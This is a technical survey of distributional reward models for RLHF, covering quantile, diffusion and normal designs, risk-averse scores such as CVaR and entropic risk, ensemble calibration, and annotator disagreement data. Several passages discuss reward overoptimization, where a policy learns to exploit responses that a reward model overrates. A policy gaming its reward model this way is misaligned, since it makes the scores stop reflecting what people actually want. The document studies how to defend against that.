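The unknown scale can change which response a risk-averse score selects. Suppose response A has a mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and B has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the score is the mean minus 0.3 times the variance, A gets 0.325 and B gets −0.075. If all rewards are doubled, A gets −0.7 and B gets −0.3, so the ranking reverses even though both versions fit every comparison equally well. Ranking by a quantile avoids this problem, because doubling the rewards also doubles each quantile and so preserves their order.

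Fang and colleagues state the result for a single factor applied to every prompt, but because each comparison concerns only one prompt, a different factor for each prompt would also leave the probabilities unchanged. If a model predicts more spread for a question about tax than for one about poetry, the comparisons don't show that people disagree more about tax. Any such difference comes from how the network generalizes.

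The averaged Bradley-Terry formula in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* does fix the scale, so doubling the four numbers in the example would raise the preference probability from about 0.68 to 0.73. But the scale depends on how much randomness the Bradley-Terry formula assumes in each choice, which nobody has measured.

Comparisons of a single pair also don't show which response divides people. If the responses have means of 1 and 0, the probability that the first is preferred is 0.76 when both standard deviations are 1. It is also 0.76 when either response has a standard deviation of 1.41 and the other has none. Comparing more responses to the same prompt helps. Four responses give six pairs and, once the scale and zero point are fixed, six unknowns, so the comparisons could in principle determine every mean and standard deviation. However, preference datasets often have only two responses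 per prompt.

The assumption that the two scores are independent is also a problem, because the same person judges both responses. Suppose half the annotators are strict and would rate $a$ at 3 and $b$ at 2, while the rest are lenient and would rate them at 5 and 4. Everyone prefers $a$. A model that had learned these distributions correctly but drew the two scores independently would sometimes pair a strict 3 for $a$ with a lenient 4 for $b$, and would predict that $a$ wins only 75% of the time. To fit the unanimous preference, the model has to shrink the spread of its score distributions. A distribution learned from comparisons therefore leaves out differences in how generous annotators are, which ratings would show.

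### Two absolute thresholds

Fang and colleagues repair the scale problem with information about single responses. They set two thresholds, $\tau_1<\tau_2$, and label whether each response's quality exceeds them. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of exceeding the thresholds and $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then the normal model requires $\mu-\tau_k=s\,z_k$ for both, and so

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad \mu=\tau_1+s\,z_1.$$

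Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response exceeds them with probabilities of 0.84 and 0.50. Then $z_1$ is about 1 and $z_2$ is 0, so the standard deviation is 2 and the mean is 1. One threshold would not be enough, because a probability of 0.84 of exceeding −1 fits both a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

In training, each response falls into one of three classes: below both thresholds, between them, or above both. The loss adds a cross-entropy term for these classes to the probit loss for comparisons. Fang and colleagues label each comparison with the fraction of annotators who preferred each response, not just the majority vote. Their error bound depends on the smaller of the two datasets, so extra comparisons cannot make up for a shortage of threshold labels. In practice, accuracy fell little when they used only half of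 the threshold labels.

The proof assumes that the threshold labels and the comparisons reflect the same underlying quality. In the experiments, the labels came from another reward model or from a DeepSeek language model acting as a judge. Fang and colleagues cut the range of the judge's scores at two points, so each response gets one fixed class, with no record of whether people would disagree about it. The thresholds do fix the standard deviation, but its value depends partly on how well the reward model can predict the judge. Asking several people whether each response clears each threshold would come closer to what the theory describes.

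### Quantile regression

Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, trains on ratings and predicts quantiles directly. For a rating $y$ and a predicted quantile $q$ at level $\tau$, the loss is

$$\rho_\tau(y,q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q.\end{cases}$$

Raising $q$ by a tiny amount $\delta$ lowers the loss by $\tau\delta$ for each rating above $q$ and raises it by $(1-\tau)\delta$ for each rating below $q$. These changes cancel when a fraction $\tau$ of the ratings lies below $q$, so the loss is smallest at the $\tau$-quantile. For the ten scores 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5 at $\tau=0.2$, the total loss is 5 at $q=1$, 4 at $q=2$ and 5 at $q=3$, so the minimum is at 2, the 20% quantile.

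Dorka uses a frozen Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that had already been trained as a Bradley-Terry reward model. Dorka runs the model once on each prompt and response and stores the features it outputs. From these features, 361 linear regressions predict 19 quantiles (5% to 95% in steps of five points) for each of 19 attributes, including helpfulness, truthfulness, safety and code readability. The attribute ratings come from eight datasets and are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with at most 60,000 examples per attribute. The largest dataset, UltraFeedback, contains ratings by an AI, so the spread in those ratings does not reflect disagreement between people.

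A second network, called the gating network, takes only the prompt as input and assigns each attribute a weight $g_m$, where the weights sum to 1. It might give readability more weight for a coding question. Dorka trains this network on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, using the mean of the combined distribution as the score. The comparisons therefore affect the weights but not the shape of any attribute's distribution.

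### Averaging quantiles is not mixing

Dorka calls the combined result a mixture, but computes it by averaging the attributes' quantiles at each level:

$$Q(\tau)=\sum_m g_m\,Q_m(\tau).$$

A mixture applies the weights to probabilities instead of quantiles. Suppose a response scores 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, both with certainty, and the two attributes have equal weight. The mixture puts half its probability at 0 and half at 1. Averaging the quantiles puts all the probability at 0.5, which hides the conflict between the two scores.

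The same thing happens with less extreme distributions. If safety and helpfulness are normally distributed with means of 0.1 and 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.05 each, averaging their quantiles gives a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and the same standard deviation. Its 5% quantile is 0.42, while that of the mixture is about 0.04, so a risk-averse score would treat the two resulting distributions very differently.

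The mean is 0.5 either way, so neither training the gating network nor using a benchmark based on the mean score can reveal the difference. Averaging can erase a conflict between attributes, such as the one between helpfulness and harmlessness in HH-RLHF, although two peaks within a single attribute can survive it.

Averaging quantiles would be correct if each person's overall score is a weighted sum of the attribute scores, and whoever is strictest on one attribute is also strictest on the others. Everyone would then give the unsafe but helpful response a 0.5. A mixture is correct if each person cares about only one attribute and the weights are the shares of people who care about each. Dorka wants conflicting preferences to appear as separate peaks, which fits the mixture better. The mixture would be easy to compute by pooling all 361 predicted values and weighting each by $g_m/19$.

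### Diffusion

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators, to avoid choosing a shape for the distribution in advance. The model generates sample scores for a response, and the samples together form the distribution.

Training starts from a real rating $r_0$, or a list of ratings on up to 19 attributes, and blends it with random noise $\epsilon$:

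$$r_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;r_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon.$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the rating remains. A small network receives the noisy value, the noise level and the frozen language model's features for the response, and learns to predict $\epsilon$. The loss is the squared error, counted only for attributes that have a rating. The best prediction depends on how people rate similar responses. If their ratings cluster at 1 and 5, a value of 4.4 at a low noise level is probably a noisy 5, so the network learns to move it towards 5 instead of towards the average of 3.

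To score a new response, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps. It does this 32 times, which gives 32 sample scores. Each step also uses *guidance*, which compares the network's prediction with and without the response's features and exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon=\hat\epsilon_{\text{without}}+\omega\,(\hat\epsilon_{\text{with}}-\hat\epsilon_{\text{without}}).$$

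At $\omega=1$ this is the ordinary prediction. Wang and colleagues set $\omega$ to 7 because that gave the best accuracy on RewardBench v2, but with guidance this strong the samples no longer follow the distribution the network learned. Using more steps should reproduce the learned process more faithfully, but accuracy fell from 65.6% at ten steps to 49.4% at 100. These settings make the average score useful for ranking, but they don't guarantee that the samples match real ratings, which Wang and colleagues test separately on data with several ratings per response.

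They also train a version on comparisons. Comparisons come without ratings to add noise to, so they make up targets one point apart, a positive one for the preferred response and a negative one for the rejected response. A Bradley-Terry term in the loss also helps the model score the preferred response higher. The spread of this version's predictions is hard to interpret. Suppose everyone agrees that a response is mediocre. It beats bad responses and loses to good ones, so responses like it receive both the high target and the low one, and the model may learn a distribution with two peaks even though people agree about the response.

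### Limits and running costs

| Design | Output for each response | What it cannot represent |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Mean and standard deviation | Several peaks, or a longer tail on one side |
| Categorical | Probabilities of, for example, ten levels | Differences smaller than the gap between levels |
| Quantile | 19 quantiles per attribute | The lowest and highest 5% of scores |
| Diffusion | 32 sample scores | Rare outcomes that 32 samples are likely to miss |

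Quantile regression has another problem, which Wang and colleagues call quantile crossing. Dorka fits each quantile separately, so the model can predict a 10% quantile of 0.42 and a 15% quantile of 0.40, which is impossible in a real distribution. Sorting the predictions restores the order but does not show which of them was wrong.

The missing tails matter for safety. If 3% of people would find a response dangerous, their scores would fall below the lowest quantile that Dorka's model predicts. An average over 32 samples would include about one such score in expectation, and more than a third of the time it would include none.

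An energy-based model also avoids assuming a fixed shape for the distribution. In *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, a network takes a response's features and a possible score, and outputs a number that is higher when the score is more probable.

Normal and categorical models need almost no extra computation to run, because they add only a few outputs to a network with billions of parameters. When Wang and colleagues timed other designs on 256 examples, an ordinary reward model took 39 milliseconds per response, Dorka's quantile model took 48 and the diffusion model took 64. Cutting the diffusion model to five steps reduced its time to 54 milliseconds. The number of samples has little effect on the time, because the model generates them in parallel. Lou and colleagues' ensemble needs more computation, since it runs three models with 8 billion parameters each.

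### One rating per response

Ratings provide the missing scale, but a model trained on them can still mistake other kinds of variation for disagreement between raters. If each response has only one rating, the data never show disagreement about the same response, so the model has to infer it from different ratings of responses that it represents as similar.

Suppose a model is trained on a thousand answers to arithmetic questions, half with a rating of 1 and half with a rating of 5, and cannot distinguish the correct answers from the incorrect ones. People might split evenly between 1 and 5 on every answer, or half the answers might be wrong and everyone would give those a 1 and the rest a 5. The model predicts the same two peaks in both cases. In the second case the uncertainty is epistemic, because a model that could check the arithmetic would predict every rating correctly.

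In general, the variance of the ratings $R$ among responses that look alike to the model has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(R\mid\text{response})\big]}_{\text{people differ about one response}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid\text{response}]\big)}_{\text{responses differ from each other}}.$$

One rating per response shows only the total variance. If a second person also rates each response, the total can be split into its parts, because half the average squared difference between the two ratings estimates the disagreement about a single response. In the arithmetic example, this estimate is 4 if people are divided and 0 if they are not.

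Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, released the individual annotations for two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained distributional reward models on every annotator's label.

The earlier public version of HelpSteer2 contained only combined ratings and left out the examples on which annotators disagreed most. Lou and colleagues trained their normal-distribution model on HelpSteer2, so if they used that version, the model's standard deviation mostly reflects differences between responses. Dorka suggests that future work train on raw, conflicting annotations of the same response.

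## Theory: turning a reward distribution into a risk-averse score

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) shows that several seemingly unrelated rules for reducing a reward distribution to a single score follow from one formula.

To compare them, suppose ten reward models score two responses to the same prompt. Eight models give the first response +2 and two give it −2, so its mean is 1.2 and its variance is 2.56. All ten give the second response 0.8.

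### The rules in use

Let $R$ be a score drawn at random from a response's distribution, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The lower quantile at level $q$, which finance calls value at risk, is

$$Q_q=\min\{z : P(R\le z)\ge q\}.$$

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, write CVaR as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta-R,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

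The $q$-quantile is always an optimal choice for the threshold $\eta$. Averaging every score at or below the quantile matches the formula for a smooth distribution, but not for a handful of separate scores. At $q=30\%$, the disputed response's quantile is +2, so this average includes all ten scores and equals 1.2. The formula gives −0.67, the average of the three lowest scores.

Coste and colleagues use two rules to combine the scores of an ensemble of reward models. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest score, $\min_i r_i$. They reason that the policy cannot exploit an overrated response if at least one model does not overrate it. Uncertainty-weighted optimization takes $\mu-\lambda\sigma^2$, the mean score minus a multiple of the variance across the ensemble, so a high score from a single faulty model also raises the penalty.

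Dorka uses expected exponential utility, $\mathbb{E}[-e^{-aR}]$, in which a larger $a$ gives low scores more influence.

| Rule | Disputed response | Rival | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.2 | 0.8 | Disputed |
| 20% quantile | −2 | 0.8 | Rival |
| 30% quantile | 2 | 0.8 | Disputed |
| 20% CVaR | −2 | 0.8 | Rival |
| 50% CVaR | 0.4 | 0.8 | Rival |
| Worst case | −2 | 0.8 | Rival |
| Mean − 0.05 × variance | 1.07 | 0.8 | Disputed |
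| Mean − 0.5 × variance | −0.08 | 0.8 | Rival |
| Exponential utility, $a=0.1$ | −0.90 | −0.92 | Disputed |
| Exponential utility, $a=1$ | −1.59 | −0.45 | Rival |

The parameter setting often matters more than the choice of rule. The quantile changes most abruptly, jumping from −2 to +2 as soon as $q$ passes 20%. CVaR rises gradually and ranks the rival higher at any $q$ below two thirds.

The variance penalty has a defect that the other rules lack, which is that it can rank a response below a rival that no model scores higher. If eight models give a response 0.8 and two give it 4.8, no model scores it below the rival and two score it far higher, but its variance is again 2.56. With $\lambda=0.5$, its score is $1.6-1.28=0.32$, which is lower than the rival's.

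### An adversary who pays to make things worse

Suppose a developer has a distribution $p$ for a response's reward but worries that it is too rosy. An imaginary adversary may replace $p$ with a worse distribution $Q$, at a price of $\beta$ per unit of KL divergence from $p$. The risk-averse score is the lowest total the adversary can reach, counting both the mean reward and the payment:

$$\tilde r=\min_{Q}\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[R]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}.$$

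Hahami and colleagues solve this with a Lagrange multiplier, but rearranging the terms also works. Let $C=\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-R/\beta}]$, and let $Q^*(r)=p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/C$, which is $p$ with extra weight on low scores. Because $\log(Q^*/p)=-r/\beta-\log C$, the total for any $Q$ equals

$$-\beta\log C+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q^*).$$

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when $Q=Q^*$. The adversary therefore does best with $Q^*$, and the score is

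$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-R/\beta}\big].$$

In finance, this is called the entropic risk measure. For the disputed response at $\beta=1$, the adversary raises the weight on −2 from 20% to 93%. This lowers the mean to −1.73, and adding the adversary's penalty of 1.27 for changing the weights gives a score of −0.46.

CVaR can also be described using an adversary that reweights the scores, but with a fixed limit on the reweighting instead of a penalty. At level $q$, the adversary can multiply the weight of any score by at most $1/q$. At $q=50\%$, it can double the combined weight of the two critical models from 20% to 40%, which gives $0.4\times(-2)+0.6\times2=0.4$, as in the table.

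Both adversaries can use only the scores that the models gave, so if all ten models overrate a response, no setting of $\beta$ or $q$ reveals the error.

Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same formula from utility theory, as the certainty equivalent of a gamble. This is the fixed payment that a person with exponential utility would accept in place of the gamble. They list properties that make it a sensible score: a guaranteed reward keeps its value, for a risk-averse person the score never exceeds the mean, and raising some rewards without lowering any cannot reduce it. The response with eight scores of 0.8 and two of 4.8 therefore cannot score below the rival, and at $\beta=1$ it gets 1.02.

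### The mean, the worst case and the variance penalty

When $\beta$ is very high, the penalty on changing the weights is so large that the adversary barely moves them, and the entropic score approaches the mean. When $\beta$ is very low, the penalty is negligible, so the adversary puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score, and the result approaches worst-case optimization. If $m$ of the $K$ models give the lowest score, the entropic score exceeds it by at most $\beta\log(K/m)$.

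The variance penalty appears when the formula is expanded in powers of $1/\beta$:

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2}-\cdots$$

Here $\kappa_3$ is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is negative if the long tail is on the low side. For a normal distribution, every term after the variance is zero, so uncertainty-weighted optimization with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$ matches the entropic score exactly. It is an approximation for other distributions.

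| $\beta$ | Weight the adversary puts on −2 | Entropic score | $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 93% | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | over 99.9% | −1.60 | −3.92 |

The entropic score ranks the disputed response first at $\beta=10$ and the rival first at $\beta=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, with the order switching at about $\beta=3.8$. The approximation is good at $\beta=10$ but too high at $\beta=1$, because it leaves out the long tail of low scores. At $\beta=0.25$ it is too low, giving −3.92, which is below every model's score, so no reweighting of the ten models could produce it. Adding the next term does not help at $\beta=1$, where the result drops to −1.10.

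Hahami and colleagues propose $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$ as a default, with $\beta$ taken from the KL penalty on the policy, so that a developer has one fewer setting to tune. They say they equate the two coefficients for simplicity, and the derivation explains the form of the variance penalty better than its size. The default may be too large in practice. Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01 in some of their reinforcement learning runs, for which the default would be $\lambda=50$ and the disputed response would score about −127. In their best-of-n tests, $\lambda=0.5$ worked best.

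Like the variance penalty, the entropic score can change its ranking when every reward is rescaled. Tripling all ten models' scores would reverse the entropic ranking at $\beta=10$ in favor of the rival, but would leave the CVaR ranking of the two responses unchanged. Bahrami and colleagues note that CVaR is *coherent* and the entropic measure is not. Coherence requires, among other things, that the score scale with the rewards. This scaling is a practical advantage of CVaR for distributions learned from comparisons alone. CVaR is also safer for distributions with very heavy lower tails, where the average of $e^{-R/\beta}$ can be unstable or infinite.

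### The same uncertainty with the opposite sign

The adversary was an assumption. Hahami and colleagues also start from Bayes' rule and get a score that rewards uncertainty.

Imagine that each response carries a hidden label, "optimal" or "not optimal", and that the chance of "optimal" is $e^{r/\beta}$. (Shifting all rewards so that the highest possible one is zero keeps this at or below 1.) Take the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the prior and condition on the label being "optimal". If the reward is known, Bayes' rule multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a constant, which is the exact solution of the usual KL-penalized objective. If the reward is uncertain, the chance of the label is the average $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{R/\beta}]$, and the equivalent score is

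$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}}=+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{R/\beta}\big].$$

This is never below the mean. For the disputed response at $\beta=1$ it is 1.78, which easily beats the rival.

The three scores differ in how they average across the models. At $\beta=1$, each of the eight favorable models would multiply the disputed response's weight in the policy by $e^2$, or 7.39, and each of the two unfavorable ones by $e^{-2}$, or 0.14. The optimistic score uses the arithmetic mean of these factors, 5.94. The ordinary mean reward corresponds to their geometric mean, 3.32, and the adversary's score to their harmonic mean, 0.63. The rival response's factor is 2.23 under all three means.

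Bayesian reasoning does not require optimism. A developer who maximizes expected reward minus the KL penalty should use the mean reward, because the objective is linear in the reward. Optimism comes from assuming that a response's probability of being "optimal" grows exponentially with its reward. The reward distribution describes the uncertainty, and the developer has to decide separately whether to be averse to it, indifferent to it or attracted by it.

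Seeking uncertainty is useful when mistakes are informative. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (a 2018 paper on exploration) gives an agent risk-seeking exponential utility so that it tries parts of its environment that it knows little about. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) describes how, in a simple choice between actions, the agent picks the uncertain one more often and so resolves the uncertainty. These agents observe the real reward after they act, but a policy trained against a frozen reward model does not, so nothing corrects an overrated response. The optimistic score is suited to choosing which responses to send to annotators, and the pessimistic score to tuning a model for release.

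### Averaging over responses

Exponential utility ranks single responses exactly as the entropic score does if $a=1/\beta$, because

$$\tilde r=-\frac1a\log\big(-\mathbb{E}_p[-e^{-aR}]\big),$$

and the right side rises whenever the utility rises. Best-of-n sampling therefore selects the same response with either. (Hahami and colleagues describe Dorka as optimizing lower quantiles, but Dorka trains on this utility and uses the lower quantiles to measure the result.)

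Reinforcement learning maximizes an average over many responses, and there the two differ. Suppose one policy always writes the rival. Another writes the disputed response half the time, and otherwise a response that all ten models score at 3. With $\beta=a=1$:

| Policy | Average entropic score | Average exponential utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always the rival | 0.80 | −0.45 |
| Half disputed, half scored 3 | 1.27 | −0.82 |

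The entropic score ranks the mixed policy higher, while exponential utility ranks the steady one higher. The entropic score penalizes disagreement about each response's reward and then averages across responses with no further penalty, so an excellent response can make up for a doubtful one. Exponential utility also penalizes variation between responses, even when every reward is known for certain. Under exponential utility with $a=1$, a small improvement to a response that scores −2 counts about 55 times as much as the same improvement to one that scores +2.

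This also gives some prompts more influence than others. If every response to one prompt scores three points lower than the responses to another, the first prompt gets about 20 times the weight at $a=1$. This difference would be arbitrary for a reward model trained on comparisons, because comparisons do not fix a zero point for each prompt. The problem is much milder for Dorka's attribute ratings, which run from 0 to 1.

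Liu, Wu and colleagues apply risk aversion only to variation between responses. Their reward model gives each response one score, and CVaR averages the scores, including the KL penalty, of the worst fraction of the policy's responses to a prompt. If the reward model reported only the mean of 1.2 for the disputed response, a policy that always wrote that response would show no risk under this objective. The objective guards against a policy that occasionally writes low-scoring responses, but it does not address uncertainty about the reward model or disagreement between people.

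### A veto for dissatisfied people

If the ten scores come from ten annotators, the two scores of −2 are two people's judgments rather than mistakes, and a risk-averse rule gives those two people extra influence over the outcome.

Under the entropic formula, this power becomes a veto when $\beta$ is less than about 1.74. However much the other eight people like the disputed response, its score cannot rise above $-2+\beta\log 5$, because $e^{-r/\beta}$ cannot fall below zero. For $\beta$ under the threshold, this ceiling is lower than the rival's score of 0.8. At $\beta=1$, the rival would still win if the eight each gave the disputed response a million points. At $\beta=10$, the ceiling is about 14, so high enough scores from the eight can outweigh the objection.

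Economists have a matching formula for incomes, the Kolm-Pollak welfare function, in which $1/\beta$ is the coefficient of inequality aversion. *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (2024) examines whether a welfare function would allow one person to lose everything so that another could become immensely rich. Kolm-Pollak functions allow this at some income levels, however high the coefficient. Whether they do depends on how much the person has to lose compared with $\beta$, as in the example.

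A veto protects a minority from responses it finds harmful or insulting. It equally protects people who object to accurate information, and it gives extra influence to anyone who exaggerates or rates everything harshly. Halpern and colleagues argue that a training objective cannot settle such questions by itself, because combining conflicting judgments requires choosing a trade-off between the values behind them.

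People's own attitudes to risk do not settle how to treat disagreement either. If fairness is what a person would choose without knowing whose place they would occupy, aversion to inequality should equal aversion to personal risk. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) tested this with gambles over people's own lives and over society. It found that 79% of participants were averse to personal risk, 87% were averse to inequality, and 73% were more averse to inequality than to personal risk. A developer may therefore have good reason to use a different $\beta$ for disagreement than for other kinds of uncertainty.

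### Insurance against model error

If the ten scores come from reward models, there is one true answer, and some of the models are wrong. By applying the penalty, the developer gives up some expected reward to avoid a bad outcome if the two models that gave low scores are right.

If the ten models correctly summarized what the data imply, the mean of 1.2 would be the best estimate of the disputed response's quality. This would be true even if the response had scored highest among thousands of candidates, because a correct estimate already allows for the chance that a high score is a fluke. A developer who cared only about average quality would then use the mean. A penalty is justified only if the harm from bad responses outweighs the benefit from good ones, or if the ensemble is overconfident about the kind of response that optimization finds. Research on overoptimization mostly relies on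 the second claim, which can be tested empirically.

Penalizing every response separately can also be too pessimistic. Suppose models 1 and 2 give response A −2, models 3 and 4 give response B −2, and all other scores are +2. Worst-case optimization gives both responses −2, so a policy that writes each half the time also gets −2. Yet that policy's average score is at least 0 under every model, because any model that gives one response −2 gives the other +2. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) therefore make the adversary choose one reward function for the whole policy. This function must be close to the learned one, but the adversary can lower rewards more for responses whose internal features are unlike those in the training data. The objective also subtracts the reward of acceptable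 reference answers, so lowering all rewards equally doesn't change it. They prove that their method is less pessimistic than penalizing each response's uncertainty.

A developer can also treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently, provided the model keeps them apart. Compare two ensembles:

- All ten models predict that 80% of people would give a response +2 and 20% would give it −2.
- Eight models predict that everyone would give it +2, and two predict that everyone would give it −2.

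Pooling all the predictions gives the same distribution for both ensembles, and so the same entropic score of −0.46 at $\beta=1$. If the developer instead averages over people within each model and then applies the entropic formula across models, the response scores 1.2 with the first ensemble and −0.46 with the second. Applying the formula over people within each model and then averaging across models swaps the two scores.

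Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, made this distinction for agents that are unsure how their environment works. Applying a utility function to each outcome makes an agent averse to chance, while applying it to the expected outcome under each model of the environment makes the agent averse to uncertainty about which model is correct. Hahami and colleagues intend their formula for uncertainty about the reward model, but it accepts any distribution, and they cite Dorka's quantile model as one possible input. Dorka says that the quantile model represents aleatoric uncertainty, so using it would make the formula penalize disagreement between people and do little to protect against errors in the reward model.

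### Calibration

A penalty is only useful if the distribution has about the right width. For disagreement among people, calibration means that if a model predicts that 20% of people will dislike a response, about 20% do. For model error, it means that the true reward is usually far from the ensemble's mean when the members disagree widely and close to it when they agree.

Reducing votes to a winner is a more likely cause of poor calibration than the Bradley-Terry loss itself. Fang and colleagues found that a Bradley-Terry model trained on such hard labels tended to be less well calibrated, even when its accuracy improved somewhat. Hahami and colleagues attribute poor calibration partly to the loss, because it treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same label. They recommend the Brier score, the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. But the true probabilities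 also minimize the expected value of the usual logarithmic loss, which works with vote shares as well as with single votes.

They also found that a normal reward model without threshold labels predicted standard deviations that were strongly correlated with its means. If the standard deviation is nearly a function of the mean, penalizing it adds little information beyond the mean.

In *RewardUQ*, Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of estimating epistemic uncertainty, including two kinds of ensemble. None was consistently best, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Each method gave an upper and a lower bound for the probability that one response is preferred to another, and in the models they examined closely the average error of these bounds was below 0.01. This measure only penalizes bounds that are too tight, so extremely wide bounds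 would score perfectly. The test also used benchmark responses, while a policy under optimization moves towards unfamiliar ones.

The same concern applies to *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), which uses conformal prediction. This technique adjusts predicted ranges until they contain the intended share of held-out labels. Its standard guarantee holds for new cases that resemble the held-out ones, but tuning the language model gradually produces responses that do not.

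The members of an ensemble also need a common zero point. A Bradley-Terry model's scores have no fixed zero, so each member may add its own constant to every score. Suppose one of the eight favorable models scores everything ten points lower. It still ranks the responses the same way, but it now gives the disputed response −8 and the rival −9.2. These are the lowest scores in the ensemble, so worst-case optimization switches to the disputed response. Yang and colleagues add a term to the loss that keeps each member's scores centered near zero, a step they say people often overlook.

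### Estimating a variance from five models

Even a well-calibrated ensemble gives a noisy estimate of variance if it has few models. For normally distributed scores, the relative error of a variance estimated from $K$ models is about $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$. Hahami and colleagues point out that this error is 71% for five models. It falls to 47% for ten, and reaching 10% would take about 200. Ensembles of that size are impractical if every member is a full model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten separate reward models based on a 2-billion-parameter language model would need roughly 90 gigabytes of storage.

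At $\beta=1$ the correct variance penalty for the disputed response is 1.28, so a 71% error is about 0.9, more than twice the 0.4 gap between the two responses' means. Small ensembles can also miss the disagreement completely. If 80% of the reward models a developer might have trained would give the response +2, the chance that five independent ones all do so is $0.8^5$, or 33%. When this happens, the estimated variance is zero, and every rule gives the response its highest possible score. A policy trained against such an ensemble will tend to find these responses.

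Using the entropic formula directly does not avoid the problem, because with few models its estimate is too high on average, and at a low $\beta$ one low score can determine the result. Hahami and colleagues therefore recommend the variance approximation for small ensembles, although this approximation can give a value below every model's score.

The definition of variance also affects the penalty in ensembles this small. Coste and colleagues divide the sum of squared deviations by $K$, while Hahami and colleagues divide by $K-1$. With five models, dividing by $K-1$ makes the penalty 25% larger for the same $\lambda$, so a $\lambda$ tuned under one definition is too large or too small under the other.

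## Tests against repeated human ratings: do predicted distributions track disagreement?

Penalizing a response for the spread of its predicted scores protects people only if that spread tracks real disagreement. Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary and distributional reward models against the individual annotations in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

### How often people disagree, and about what

In MultiPref, annotators chose the better of two responses and marked it as slightly or significantly better, or called the pair a tie. In HelpSteer2, annotators rated each response from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. They call preferences *diverging* if annotators favored different responses and at least one preference was significant. Preferences diverge in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11%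 of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least two annotators significantly preferred opposite responses.

These shares alone do not show that people want different things. If every pair had a clearly better response and each of four annotators independently picked the wrong one 12% of the time, about 40% of pairs would still contain a dissenting vote. Zhang and colleagues therefore read samples of divided pairs and labelled the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Some of the more common ones were:

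| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two refusals with different wording | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

For a MultiPref prompt about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, annotators disagreed about which of two responses was better. One response had 356 words and the other had 53.

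Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences and not from annotators' mistakes. Their labels are indirect evidence for this, because the researchers inferred the causes from the text and looked only at pairs on which annotators disagreed. Responses may differ in length just as often when annotators agree on the winner. The labelling also involved judgment, and three of the researchers agreed moderately when they labelled the same 50 pairs from each dataset (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

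### Ordinary reward models on divided pairs

If an ordinary reward model reflected disagreement, it would give similar scores to two responses that people are divided about. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset, using models they trained from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined ratings, gave scores that differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed on a winner and by 0.86 when most of them called the pair a tie. The gap was 1.22 on diverging pairs and 1.34 on the most sharply divided ones. The model therefore favored one response about 85% as strongly when people sharply disagreed as when they agreed.

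This is partly because combined labels hide minority votes. Training on every vote mostly made the Bradley-Terry model less confident about everything, though it should have helped, since a 3–1 split then gives a target probability of 75%. On MultiPref, the average probability the model gave to the response it scored higher fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 on ties, and the model became no better at telling divided pairs from agreed ones.

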